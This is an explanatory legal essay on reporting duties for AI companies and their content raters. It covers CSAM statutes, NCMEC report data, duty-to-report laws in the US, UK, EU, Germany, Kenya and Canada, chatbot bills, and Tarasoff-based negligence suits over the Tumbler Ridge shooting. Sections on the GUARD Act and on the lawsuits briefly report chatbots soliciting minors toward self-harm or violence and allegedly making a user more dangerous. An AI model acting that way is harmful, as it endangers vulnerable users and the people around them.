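A reviewer who saves an illegal image as proof, or sends it to a supervisor, could be committing a crime under section 2252A of the U.S. Code, *Certain activities relating to material constituting or containing child pornography*. Knowingly possessing such an image carries up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if the child is under 12 or has not reached puberty. Knowingly distributing one carries between 5 and 20 years, and Congress made no exception for sending it to a colleague with good intentions. Prosecutors are unlikely to pursue a reviewer who emails one picture to a manager in a panic, but the reviewer would be depending on their discretion.

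Congress did create a defence, but it is narrow:

- The person had fewer than three images.
- The person acted promptly and in good faith.
- The person did not keep the images or let anyone other than a law enforcement agency see them.
- The person took reasonable steps to destroy the images, or reported the matter to a law enforcement agency and gave it access to them.

A worker who shows the picture to a colleague fails the third condition. The defence also applies only to possessing or viewing the images, so it doesn't help someone accused of distributing them. Destroying the image can satisfy the fourth condition, but a reviewer should not delete anything from the company's system, because the company will need the file for its report and must then preserve it for a year.

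A rater who opens a file by accident has some protection, because the offence requires a person to view the material knowingly and intentionally, and a rater opening the next task in a queue doesn't know what is in it. That protection weakens if the rater recognises the image and goes back to look at it again.

Section 2258B of the U.S. Code, *Limited liability for the reporting, storage, and handling of certain visual depictions*, is the main protection for people who handle these images at work. It bars lawsuits and criminal charges against a provider and its directors, employees and agents over how they carry out the provider's duties to report and preserve evidence. It doesn't apply if they commit intentional misconduct, act with malice, recklessly risk physical injury, or act for a purpose unrelated to those duties.

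A safety reviewer who confirms illegal images so that the company can report them is doing what Congress intended. A rater's legal position is less secure, because a contractor may not count as the company's "agent". Even if the contractor does, saving a copy to a personal laptop is not part of the company's reporting process. The REPORT Act added protection for "vendors", but only for those that NCMEC itself has hired and designated, not for the outsourcing firms that employ raters.

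A good motive doesn't exempt people who test AI models either. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, says in Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that testers who check whether a model will produce CSAM work "with one hand tied behind their backs", because they could break the law if it does. Arkansas has exempted such tests from its own law, but it cannot exempt testers from federal law.

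A reviewer can report an image without moving it. The task number, the time and a short written description are enough for an authorised colleague to find the file. Once a provider has reported an image, it must also minimise the number of employees who can see it, so letting staff post such files in a group chat exposes the company to legal risk. The CyberTipline also accepts reports from the public, and received more than 170,000 of them in 2025. A worker who used it should describe the image and not attach it, because the REPORT Act protects people who send NCMEC a copy of an image only if they appear in it as a child or represent someone who does.

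### What goes into a report

Section 2258A requires a provider to give NCMEC its own contact details and the facts of the apparent offence. Almost everything that would help the police find the offender or the child is optional. The provider has "sole discretion" over whether to include the user's name, email address and internet address, the time of the upload, the image and the surrounding conversation. It can leave all of these out and still comply, even if nobody can then act on the report.

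The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, and more than 10% of those from technology companies did not contain enough information for NCMEC to determine where the offence took place. More than half the reports from some companies had this problem, including those from the AI businesses Amazon AI Services, xAI, Character Technologies (companion chatbots) and Invoke AI (image generation). In a letter quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026), NCMEC accused companies of boasting about how many reports they file while failing to disclose that millions "lack basic information".

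NCMEC counted 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, but these figures need careful interpretation. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* breaks down the 2025 figure.

| What the 2025 reports concerned | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services reports with no actionable information | 1.1 million |
| A user altering or engaging with a CSAM file, with no text prompt included | over 145,000 |
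| Some connection with AI, but too little information to tell what it was | over 133,000 |
| A user uploading a file and typing prompts to try to generate CSAM | over 30,000 |
| CSAM that other companies found in training data | over 12,000 |
| A user generating or possessing AI-made CSAM | over 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | over 3,000 |

Amazon's reports came from scanning billions of pieces of public content that it might use to train its models, not from monitoring chatbot users. Its software found 1,098,047 possible matches. Human reviewers confirmed 4,376, and the other 99.6% were false positives, according to Amazon (2026). Newspaper readers had got the impression that AI was producing huge numbers of abuse images. As Stanford CIS explains, the "Generative AI" label on NCMEC's form can mean several different things, and Amazon filed 380,000 of the 485,000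 reports with that label in the first half of 2025.

Amazon's mistake is a good argument for having people check what software finds before a company reports it. Investigators lose time when they receive a million false reports. Human review also has drawbacks, because somebody has to see the images and a delay could matter if a child is in danger. Amazon now has people confirm what its software finds on the public web before it files a report, and it has retracted the false reports, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026).

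### xAI's answer to Senator Grassley

Chuck Grassley, the Republican who chairs the committee, wrote to Elon Musk on 8 April 2026. NCMEC had told Grassley that xAI's reports had improved but could improve further. Grassley (2026) asked what feedback NCMEC had given xAI on its reports, what xAI had changed, and how it was improving the information on users' locations.

Wifredo Fernández, who runs xAI's government affairs in the Americas, replied two weeks later. xAI had filed no reports for 2024, but Fernández (2026) wrote that it submitted more than 135,000 in 2025 and over 127,000 more by 22 April 2026, about three times the daily rate of the year before. NCMEC had complained in late 2025 that the reports lacked useful details. By 10 January, xAI had resubmitted fuller reports on 28,255 users. It had also rebuilt its software so that every new report would include internet addresses that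 help locate the user, and names, email addresses and phone numbers where xAI had them.

NCMEC's account supports much of this. In its 2025 report, NCMEC noted "significant reporting improvements" from xAI in early 2026, and in August it told Grassley that all eight companies he had questioned had improved. xAI now includes location information in most of its reports and, where relevant, the prompt the user typed to generate an image. The committee credits Grassley's inquiry, but xAI says it finished resubmitting the old reports three months before he wrote to Musk, so NCMEC's earlier complaint seems to have prompted at least that work.

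The number of reports a company files is a poor measure of how much abuse occurs on its service. xAI filed about as many in under four months as OpenAI did in six, but a company that searches harder will find more. OpenAI also says that it may file several reports about one user or image, and that it counts supplementary reports separately. Fernández didn't say how many of xAI's reports began with a human reviewer, or whether the workers who told Business Insider about CSAM had a way to report it.

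### Duties in Britain, Canada and the European Union

American companies' reports cover much of the world. About 77% of CyberTipline reports in 2025 involved users outside the United States, and NCMEC works with law enforcement in 170 countries and territories. A company that reports to NCMEC may still have duties under local law, and legislators in Britain, Canada and the EU have been working on changes to their laws.

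Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 contains a duty to report child sexual exploitation and abuse to the National Crime Agency. Ministers bring the duty into force and set its details through separate regulations. A foreign company that already reports the material to a body such as NCMEC does not have to report it twice. The British definition is broader than the American list and includes obscene drawings and cartoons of children, so it would cover a cartoon-style AI image that an American company may leave unreported. But the duty applies only to search engines and to services on which users can encounter each other's content, so a chatbot that only talks to one person at a time may fall outside it. The British government has said it will close this gap.

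Canada's 2011 reporting law requires a company that provides internet access, hosting or email to the public to notify the police if it has reasonable grounds to believe that someone has used its service for a CSAM offence. The company must also preserve the related data. The 2011 law set this period at 21 days, and the government has proposed a year. As in the United States, lawyers can argue over whether legislators meant the law to cover chatbots.

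Canadian law differs most on written stories. The Criminal Code covers written material whose main characteristic is describing, for a sexual purpose, illegal sexual activity with someone under 18. In 2001, the Supreme Court of Canada made an exception for works that people create alone and keep entirely to themselves. A story that a user asks a company's chatbot to write may not qualify, so a reviewer who handles Canadian conversations shouldn't assume that text is always lawful.

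In 2022 the European Commission proposed requiring companies to report child sexual abuse to a new EU centre, and the European Parliament and member states were still negotiating the plan at the start of 2026. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires hosting services to tell the authorities promptly when they learn of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, which can include the sexual abuse of a child. OpenAI publishes transparency reports under the Act, but it is not settled whether a private chatbot conversation counts as hosting. Where the reporting duty applies, it is stricter than the American one in one respect, because the confession about the nephew could trigger it even though the user had made no images and enticed nobody online.

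## Does anyone have to report other crimes and threats?

In most common-law countries, a person who learns of a crime doesn't have to tell the police. English law once punished people who hid a serious crime they knew about, an offence called misprision of felony, but Parliament abolished it for England in 1967. A rater in London who reads a tax fraudster's confession and doesn't report it commits no offence. There are exceptions, and some bind the individual reviewer even when the company has no duty.

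Terrorism is one exception in Britain. Under the Terrorism Act 2000, anyone with information they know or believe might help prevent an attack or catch a terrorist must pass it on as soon as reasonably practicable. Someone who fails to do so without a reasonable excuse faces up to 10 years in prison. The duty falls on individuals, so it applies to raters as well as managers. Northern Ireland still has a general duty to report serious crimes.

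### Concealing a felony in the United States

Misprision of felony has been a federal crime since 1790 and carries up to three years in prison under 18 U.S.C. 4. The law applies to anyone who knows that someone has committed a federal felony, "conceals" it and does not tell the authorities as soon as possible. Courts have long held that failing to report the felony isn't enough for a conviction. Prosecutors must also show that the person took an active step to hide it, such as destroying evidence or lying to an investigator. In *United States v. Olson* (2017), a federal appeals court added that the person must have known the offence was a felony.

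A rater who reads a confession to bank fraud and closes the task has therefore not committed misprision, but one who deletes the conversation to protect the user might have. The law applies to companies as well as individuals, so a manager who has a chat log destroyed to keep it from the FBI could expose both themselves and their employer to prosecution.

Misprision also requires that someone has already committed a felony. A plan can qualify if the planning is itself a federal felony, as some conspiracies are, but a lone user who is thinking about a shooting may not have committed one yet. On the known facts, OpenAI didn't commit misprision when it closed Jesse Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 without telling the police. The company stayed silent about a possible future attack, and nobody has shown that it hid a past crime.

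### Texas and Ohio

Some states go further than Congress. In Texas, a person who observes a felony that may have killed or seriously injured someone must report it immediately, unless reporting would be dangerous or a reasonable person would think somebody had already reported it. Failing to report is a misdemeanour punishable by up to a year in jail. The law almost certainly doesn't apply to a reviewer who reads "I hit him with the bottle and he stopped moving", because reading an account of an attack isn't observing it. It is less clear whether the law applies to a reviewer who hears the attack itself in a voice recording.

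In Ohio, anyone who knows that a felony has been or is being committed must report it to the police, even if they didn't see it happen. The maximum penalty for not reporting is 30 days in jail. The user in the first section told the chatbot to leave the warehouse job out of a cover letter because "I quit after I set the fire there". A rater in Columbus who reads this can be sure only that an anonymous person typed it. But under Ohio law, a person knows a fact if they are aware that it probably exists, so the rater wouldn't have to be certain. That one line probably falls short of this standard, but a detailed confession that matches a fire in the local news might meet it.

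Ohio excuses people who learn of a crime through certain protected relationships, such as lawyer and client or doctor and patient. A rater's confidentiality agreement with an AI company does not qualify. The law also protects people who make a required report from liability for breaking a confidence. Prosecutors rarely use this offence, and a case against a chatbot rater seems unlikely, but an Ohio reviewer has a personal legal reason to escalate a convincing confession promptly and keep a record of doing so.

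### Child abuse

Every American state requires some people, called mandated reporters, to report suspected child abuse. Most states list professions, such as teachers, doctors and social workers. About 18 states, including Texas, Florida and New Jersey, extend the duty to every adult. Florida treats a knowing and wilful failure to report as a felony.

These laws can create a personal duty for a rater that the AI company doesn't share. The previous section described a user who writes "I abused my nephew last summer", a confession that may not trigger the company's duty to report to NCMEC. In Texas, a person must report immediately if they have reasonable cause to believe that abuse by anyone has harmed a child. A rater in Houston who takes the confession seriously may well have reasonable cause. The report has to go to the police or the state's child protection department, so telling only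 a team leader at an outsourcing firm doesn't satisfy the law.

The duty is still uncertain for someone who reads anonymous chats. State legislators had in mind neighbours and teachers who know the child, and the nephew could live in another state or country. Many states also define abuse more narrowly than Texas, covering only what a parent or carer does. A mandated reporter in this position should escalate the conversation, ask the company in writing whether it will report, and check the state's rules that day, because the duty remains even if the company does nothing.

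A few states have rules for people who find illegal pictures while working on computers. California requires "commercial computer technicians", who repair, install or service computers for a fee, to report sexual images of children. Their employer can appoint one person to receive reports, and a technician who tells that person has met the duty. Raters don't repair or service computers, so the category fits them badly. California also treats a company that provides an electronic communication or remote computing service to the public as complying if it follows the federal rules on CSAM. Appointing one person to receive reports would suit AI companies well, because each worker would know whom to tell and that telling them is enough.

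Every state gives people who report suspected abuse in good faith immunity from civil and criminal liability, and federal law makes that immunity a condition of certain grants. It protects a reporter who turns out to be wrong, but not one who invents an accusation. It may not cover other things the reporter does. For example, a rater who reports one conversation but also copies 199 unrelated ones could still face a claim over the unrelated ones.

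### The European Union and Germany

Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires companies, not their staff, to report any suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety, whether the crime has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. The company must send all the relevant information it has to the police or courts of the member state concerned. If it can't tell which country that is, it can report to Europol or the authorities where it is based.

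This is a much lower threshold than OpenAI's "imminent and credible risk". Suppose that in June, after several weeks of questions about guns, a user in Lyon writes, "When school starts again in September I'm going to make them all pay." A company that reports only imminent danger might wait. Article 18 doesn't mention imminence, so a suspicion that the user is likely to attack the school would be enough to require a report.

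The Act defines hosting as storing information that a user has provided, at the user's request. The best argument for including chatbots is that they store the user's half of the conversation in this way. ChatGPT keeps a history that users can reopen and search, and a threat normally appears in what the user typed, not in the reply. Hosting doesn't have to be public, and private cloud storage counts. The argument against including chatbots is that people use them to get answers, which the company generates with its own model. If a court saw storage as a by-product of generating text, it might decide that the service isn't hosting, or that only saved chats and uploaded files count. The case for a duty to report would then be weakest for a temporary chat that the user has asked the company not to keep.

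Until a court or the European Commission settles this, an AI company would be sensible to act as if Article 18 applied. An unnecessary report about a serious suspicion would do less harm than a missed one, although it could still hurt an innocent user. The Act forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor, so Article 18 covers what the company has become aware of and doesn't oblige it to search.

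Germany also requires anyone who credibly learns of a plan to commit certain grave crimes, while they can still be prevented, to report it in time to the authorities or the person in danger. Section 138 of its Criminal Code lists these crimes, which include murder, robbery, kidnapping for ransom and several kinds of arson. The duty doesn't cover crimes that are already over. Failing to report is punishable by up to five years in prison, or up to one year if the failure was grossly careless rather than deliberate.

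The word "credibly" means that a reviewer doesn't have to report obvious fiction or a joke. A reviewer can also avoid punishment by preventing the crime in another way. Escalating the case inside the company could do this if the company calls the police, but a reviewer in Germany who hears nothing back shouldn't assume that their duty has ended.

### The same plan in three cities

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to turn this into a checklist: "We take the jeweller on Thursday when he locks up. His wife gets two days to find the money, or he loses a finger." Nothing in the rest of the conversation suggests that it is fiction. Raters in Austin, Berlin and Nairobi each receive the conversation to review, and none of them can see the user's name.

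The rater in Austin probably has no duty to report. Texas law requires people to report a felony they observe, and this one hasn't happened. The word "we" suggests a conspiracy, which may already be a federal crime, but the rater isn't concealing it. The jeweller is an adult, so the child-abuse law doesn't apply either.

For a rater in Berlin, kidnapping for ransom is on the German list, and the police can still prevent it. If the message is credible, the rater personally has to make sure that the police or the jeweller find out in time. German lawyers could disagree about whether this duty covers a kidnapping in another country, but the rater doesn't know where the jeweller is and shouldn't delay the warning to research the question.

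Kenya's Penal Code, which dates from British colonial rule, makes it an offence to know that someone plans to commit a felony and fail to use all reasonable means to prevent it. The rater in Nairobi may therefore have a duty that the one in Austin does not, though the rule's application to someone who reads strangers' chats for an overseas company is untested. An anonymous message may not amount to knowledge, and the offence may not cover a felony planned abroad. If the rule does apply, the rater could argue that immediately escalating the chat as urgent was the only reasonable means of prevention, since the Nairobi police can't identify a user from a task number.

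The AI company's own duty doesn't change with the rater's location. Article 18 depends on whether the company offers the service to people in the EU, and employing a rater in Berlin doesn't bring a user in Ohio under the Act. A company that gives all its raters the same instructions should write them for the strictest place where it employs anyone. In practice, all three raters should escalate the message at once and mark it as a danger to life with a deadline of Thursday.

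### What Canada's Bill C-34 would change

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The bill, Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026), would regulate large AI chatbots along with social media and create a Digital Safety Commission to enforce the rules. It doesn't require a chatbot company to report a violent user to the police.

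It does four other things that bear on the question:

- The Commission must publish guidelines on when a company "should notify" the RCMP, what information it should send, and how.
- If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, or to harm themselves, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where they can talk to a person.
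- The company must give the Commission its criteria for notifying the police, "if any", and report how many times it did so, which agencies it told and in what circumstances.
- The government could add further measures for these emergencies by regulation.

The guidelines would apply when content gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. Like the European rule, they don't mention imminence. If OpenAI's staff read Van Rootselaar's messages as pointing to real violence, as the Wall Street Journal reported, the case would very likely have met this standard in June 2025. The guidelines would give David Eby, British Columbia's premier, the national threshold he asked for, but only as advice. A company that ignored them would not break any of the duties the bill places on chatbots.

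A later government might try to make notification compulsory through the power to add measures by regulation, without a new act of Parliament. Opponents could reply that Parliament had deliberately chosen guidelines instead. The scope of the law also depends on regulations. BLG's *Canada moves to regulate online safety*, a law firm's summary, notes that the bill doesn't yet set the number of users a chatbot must have before the rules apply. The summary gives the maximum administrative penalty as $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, with higher fines for offences.

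Under the disclosure rule, a company with no criteria would have to say so, and a company with criteria would have to publish much of what OpenAI has so far kept private. Companies could withhold trade secrets, and the public version must leave out the circumstances of each notification.

The bill is not yet law. *‘Waiting too long’* (Griffin, 2026) reports that the House of Commons had not yet held its second-reading debate on 23 October. By 5 December the heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026). The governing Liberals have a majority, so they can decide which amendments pass. Debate in committee has mostly been about a ban on social media accounts for under-16s and the definition of hate speech. The police guidelines have attracted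 less attention, though Marc Miller, the minister responsible, mentioned Tumbler Ridge when he defended the bill.

### American bills

Very few of the many American chatbot bills address reporting to the police. In their *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, Gluck and Fryc counted 98 bills in 34 states and three federal proposals as of March 2026. Their table of the 18 bills that had advanced furthest includes a code for emergency reports to law enforcement, but they gave that code to none of them.

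The laws states have passed mostly concern suicide. According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*, all twelve enacted laws on companion chatbots, which can sustain something like a relationship with the user, require the company to refer suicidal users to a crisis service. Connecticut and Rhode Island extend this requirement to users who talk about harming others or about imminent violence. Such a referral gives the user a phone number but does not directly protect the person the user wants to hurt.

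Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC* that some of the new measures include "a duty to report certain high-risk outcomes", which sounds closer to a police report. He doesn't say who would receive the reports, and it may not be the police. California's existing law, for example, will require companies to report every year from July 2027, but to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention and without any information that identifies a user.

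A California bill would have required companies to have a person review some chatbot conversations, but not to report them to the authorities. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026) analyses the version that legislators considered in April. Under that version, a user's first credible statement that they wanted to harm themselves or someone else would trigger a warning. After a second within 72 hours, the chatbot would have to stop replying until a human moderator had read the statements in context, chosen a course of action and documented the reasons. The moderator could notify the authorities, but the company's own policy would determine when to do so, as it does now.

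Other proposals would punish companies for what their chatbots do. The federal GUARD Act passed the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously on 30 April 2026. *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office, describes criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots solicit minors to commit self-harm or violence, and a ban on AI companions for minors, but no duty to report users. Perry's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026) reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called in September for criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crime. Either approach might make companies more careful, but a company could comply by having the chatbot refuse to help, without telling anyone about the user.

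On 3 December 2026, 21 prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies asking that people review high-risk conversations about firearms and refer serious threats to the police or a mental health crisis team. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) also reports that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting the police about users who plan to harm others. That seems to conflict with OpenAI's April statement that "we notify law enforcement" of imminent and credible risks, but both can be true if "mandatory" means enforceable by someone outside the company. The promise is voluntary, and OpenAI can change it, as it has changed the wording before.

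### Should companies have to report threats?

The main argument for a legal duty is that a company shouldn't set its own threshold for reporting when other people's lives may depend on it. Calling the police on a customer brings bad publicity, and a company loses little if it stays silent and someone dies, unless a court later makes it pay. If a statute had set the threshold in the Tumbler Ridge case, the staff who wanted to call the police could have cited it, and the managers would have needed a legal reason to refuse.

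Supporters can also point to duties that already exist. Canadian doctors must report suspected child abuse, banks must report suspicious transactions, and internet companies must report CSAM. Robert Diab, a Canadian law professor, accepts these examples in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* but thinks they are misleading. He argues that a chatbot company has to interpret language and predict what someone will do, with far less information than a doctor or a bank has. Even health professionals who know a patient's history find this difficult. The company has only fragments of text, many of them from crime novels, games and people venting.

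Diab's example is the Tumbler Ridge shooter. OpenAI knew only what she had typed, whereas the local police had been to her home several times for mental health calls, and she had been hospitalized involuntarily more than once. The police had also seized guns from the household and later had to deal with a petition for their return from the lawful owner, who was not the shooter.

This shows that OpenAI lacked context, but it can also be an argument for reporting. The police had the context and, as far as anyone has said, didn't know about the conversations. An officer who knew about the hospital stays and the guns might have read a report from OpenAI very differently from a manager in San Francisco. Diab could reply that people who already knew so much didn't prevent the attack, so one more warning might have changed nothing. Both are guesses about what would have happened. In general, though,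 missing context is a better reason for the company to avoid accusing a user than to withhold information from people who could check it.

Over-reporting is a more serious problem. A company that can be fined for silence but not for a false alarm will send the police every ambiguous message, and Diab warns that officers would then have to sort the real threats from the rest. Amazon's million useless reports to NCMEC, described in the previous section, show what can happen when a company reports its software's findings before anyone has checked them. Legislators could reduce the incentive by requiring a report only when a trained reviewer has read the conversation and judged the threat credible, and by protecting companies that make a reasonable decision, whether or not they report. Even then, any duty with a low threshold would send officers to the homes of people who meant nothing by what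 they wrote. A later section covers how many false positives to expect.

Opponents also object to the surveillance a duty might require. Michael Geist, another Canadian law professor, made this case in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* in March 2026, before the government introduced C-34. He pointed out that the previous online safety bill had excluded private messages and any duty to search for harmful content. The government had added these safeguards after critics attacked a 2021 proposal that included monitoring and rapid reports to the police. Geist sees little difference between typing something into a chatbot and typing it into a search engine, a text or an email. He would regulate chatbots by making companies disclose their safety policies.

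C-34 partly supports his concern. It exempts private messages on social media from its duties, but not conversations with chatbots. It repeats that companies needn't search for "harmful content", but that term covers categories such as incitement and terrorist material, and a private statement like "I'm going to kill my landlord" doesn't clearly fall within it.

Luke Neilson, a writer from a civil liberties group that campaigns against the bill, goes further. He argues in the Epoch Times that a company can't interrupt every conversation about violence unless it monitors them all, and that vague rules and large penalties will then push it to tell the police too much. He is right that software would have to examine every message, but a chatbot already does that to reply, so an automatic interruption need not put any more conversations in front of a human. Neilson also reads the crisis provision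 as a rule about referring conversations to outside services, possibly including the police. The bill requires the chatbot to direct the user to a service, and the user can decide whether to call.

Like the American law on CSAM, a duty to report only what a company already knows would not force it to search. It would also share that law's weakness, since companies that look less would have less to report, and a company with a careful review team would carry most of the legal risk. No version of the duty avoids this problem entirely. Legislators can require some monitoring, with the loss of privacy that Geist describes, or accept that the duty will fall hardest on the companies that already review conversations carefully.

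People may also stop confiding in chatbots if they think the police could hear about it, as Diab expects. That would be a loss for someone who needs to describe a violent fantasy in order to understand it. However, OpenAI and Anthropic already refer users to the police, so some of that effect exists without a law. A published threshold could even reassure users who now have to guess what gets reported, if it is high enough that most of them are well below it.

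Some commentators have suggested sending reports to an independent agency of trained threat assessors, who would pass only the serious ones to the police. Canadian banks already report suspicious transactions to a body that works this way. Diab concedes that this could reduce over-reporting and make decisions more accountable, but the agency would still be reading fragments that software had picked out of millions of private conversations. It could make better use of them if it could check police and medical records, but a government office would then hold what people confided to chatbots alongside their psychiatric history. Supporters of the idea seem less worried about this than they should be.

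Diab prefers voluntary standards that companies work out with the police, mental health experts and the government. After the shooting, Sam Altman assured Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that OpenAI would set up a direct line to the RCMP and review past cases. These steps are useful, and the government got them within weeks. But voluntary standards let the company set the threshold for reporting, which was the original complaint.

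The wording of a reporting standard would matter at least as much as whether it was compulsory. A law that required companies to report "imminent" threats would have let OpenAI's managers make the same decision in June 2025. C-34's standard, even as a guideline, would have made that decision harder to justify. If legislators create a duty, a reasonable version would apply when a trained safety reviewer finds grounds to suspect a real risk of death or serious injury, whenever the attack might happen. It would also require the company to tell the police both what it knows and what it doesn't.

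The duty to report should fall on the company, not on individual reviewers. A rater with one anonymous conversation and a few minutes to read it can't investigate, and the threat of prosecution would encourage raters to escalate everything or to avoid reading closely. Legislators could instead require the company to give every rater a direct way to reach its safety team, which neither C-34 nor the Californian bill requires.

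## Can a company be liable to victims for staying silent?

Even if no statute requires a company to report a threat, victims may be able to sue it for negligence. People harmed by the Tumbler Ridge shooting are trying to do this in California. No court has yet decided whether an AI company owes anyone a warning.

A victim who sues for negligence has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant breached it by being careless, that the breach caused an injury, and that the law compensates that kind of injury. All four are easy to prove if a driver looks at her phone, hits a cyclist and breaks his leg. Drivers owe cyclists a duty of care, she breached it by looking at her phone, and this caused a broken leg, which the law compensates.

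Silence is different because there is usually no duty to act. *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (Kruger, 2021), a California Supreme Court opinion, gives the example of someone who comes across a stranger drowning. That person generally has no legal duty to help, and neither does someone who stumbles on a mugging. The law leaves people free to decide whether to help strangers, partly because courts would struggle to assign blame if fifty people failed to rescue someone. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs need an exception to this rule, and they rely on one the same court created in 1976.

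### Tarasoff v. Regents

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. He didn't name her, but Moore could easily have worked out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore asked the campus police to help commit Poddar to a mental hospital. Officers detained him, decided he was rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior then ordered staff to destroy Moore's notes and take no further steps to confine Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her in October.

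That is her parents' account, which the court had to assume was true in deciding whether they could sue. Tobriner (1976) wrote for the majority in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* that they could sue the therapists for failing to warn her. A therapist who determines, or under professional standards should have determined, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone else must use reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the case, this might mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps.

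The duty rests on what lawyers call a special relationship, here the one between a therapist and a patient. Moore had never met Tarasoff, but his relationship with Poddar was enough to create the duty. The campus police had no such relationship with Tarasoff or Poddar, so her parents could not sue the officers who let him go. Moore had told the police, but that wasn't enough, because reasonable care could still require someone to warn Tarasoff after they released Poddar.

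Psychiatrists' organisations told the court that therapists can't predict violence reliably and are wrong more often than right. Tobriner accepted that prediction is difficult, and held that a reasonable judgement isn't negligent just because it proves wrong. But he called unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay for the lives of possible victims". He also thought it mattered that a warning, unlike hospital confinement, doesn't take away the patient's liberty.

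Most states adopted some version of the duty, although *Where the Public Peril Begins* (Buckner and Firestone, 2000) says many observers had expected California's courts to cut the decision back and other states to ignore it. In 1983 the California Supreme Court extended the duty. A patient had shot a woman whom his therapists had not warned, and the court let her small son, who was beside her, sue as well.

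California's legislature then narrowed the duty. Under section 43.92 of the Civil Code, which FindLaw reproduces, a victim can sue a psychotherapist for failing to protect them from a patient only if the patient communicated "a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim or victims". A therapist who hears such a threat can avoid liability by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police. According to *Back to the Past in California*, a history of the law, legislators meant this to be one way to satisfy the duty, not the only one.

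### California's test today

In *Brown*, a taekwondo coach had sexually abused three teenagers. They sued USA Taekwondo, which governs the sport, and the United States Olympic Committee, which oversees USA Taekwondo. An appeals court let the claim against USA Taekwondo go ahead because it had registered the coach, disciplined him and eventually banned him, which gave it some control over what he did. The Olympic Committee had no direct control over the coach, so the court dismissed the claim against it.

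Kruger approved the appeals court's method without deciding whether it had reached the right result. Under that method, a court must first find a basis for a duty to protect. This can be the defendant's special relationship with the dangerous person, if it includes an ability to control them, or with the victim, if it gives the victim a right to expect protection. A statute or a promise to help can also create a duty.

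If the court finds a basis, it then considers seven factors from an earlier case, *Rowland v. Christian*:

- how foreseeable the harm was
- how certain it is that the plaintiff suffered an injury
- how closely the defendant's conduct is connected with the injury
- how much moral blame the defendant deserves
- whether a duty would help prevent future harm
- how much a duty would burden the defendant, and how it would affect the community
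- whether insurance is available, and at what cost

The Rowland factors can limit or remove a duty, but they can't create one. A court applies them to a whole category of cases, not just the one before it. For example, a landlord has a special relationship with tenants, but the California Supreme Court refused to make landlords turn away people they believe to be gang members. Such a rule would have led to discrimination based on race and appearance without doing much to prevent shootings.

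A plaintiff doesn't have to prove a special relationship, or any other basis for a duty to protect, if the defendant's own conduct increased the danger. People must take reasonable care not to endanger others, including strangers, although a court can use the Rowland factors to make an exception to that duty too. Plaintiffs who sue AI companies therefore usually claim both that the company stayed silent about a dangerous user and that its chatbot made the user more dangerous.

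### Testing the Tumbler Ridge argument

The families of those killed or injured filed seven suits in April 2026, and thirty more people sued on 2 September. The province of British Columbia and the local school board sued on 21 September (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). There were 41 suits by mid-November. They name OpenAI companies and Sam Altman as defendants, not the reviewers. One claim is that OpenAI was negligent because it knew Van Rootselaar was dangerous and didn't tell the police. To win on that claim, the plaintiffs have to establish several things, some much easier than others.

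The plaintiffs first need to show a special relationship between OpenAI and Van Rootselaar. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argued in an October filing that ChatGPT acted as something like a therapist for Van Rootselaar and other users. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that "neither defendants nor ChatGPT" are licensed psychotherapists. A 1988 ruling helps the company, because the California Supreme Court held that church counsellors who weren't therapists had no duty to prevent the suicide of a young man they had counselled. OpenAI's reviewers had less contact with Van Rootselaar than those counsellors had with the young man, since they only read messages to ChatGPT.

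OpenAI could still have had a special relationship with Van Rootselaar without being her psychotherapist, because courts have also found such relationships between employers and employees, colleges and students, and innkeepers and guests. USA Taekwondo may be a better comparison than a therapist because, like OpenAI, it registered a person, monitored their behaviour and banned them for breaking its rules. But registration gave the coach access to the girls he abused, and losing it could have taken that access away. OpenAI could only control Van Rootselaar's access to ChatGPT, and she got around its ban by opening a second account. It couldn't keep her away from a gun or a school. Because OpenAI had so little control over her, the relationship is the weakest part of the plaintiffs' argument.

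OpenAI's reply about psychotherapists could also weaken its defense. Section 43.92 protects psychotherapists from lawsuits, so a company that isn't one can't claim that protection. If a court found that OpenAI had a duty like Moore's, it might apply the broader 1976 rule, which doesn't include the legislature's requirement of a serious threat against an identifiable victim. The court could still impose a similar limit when it considered the Rowland factors.

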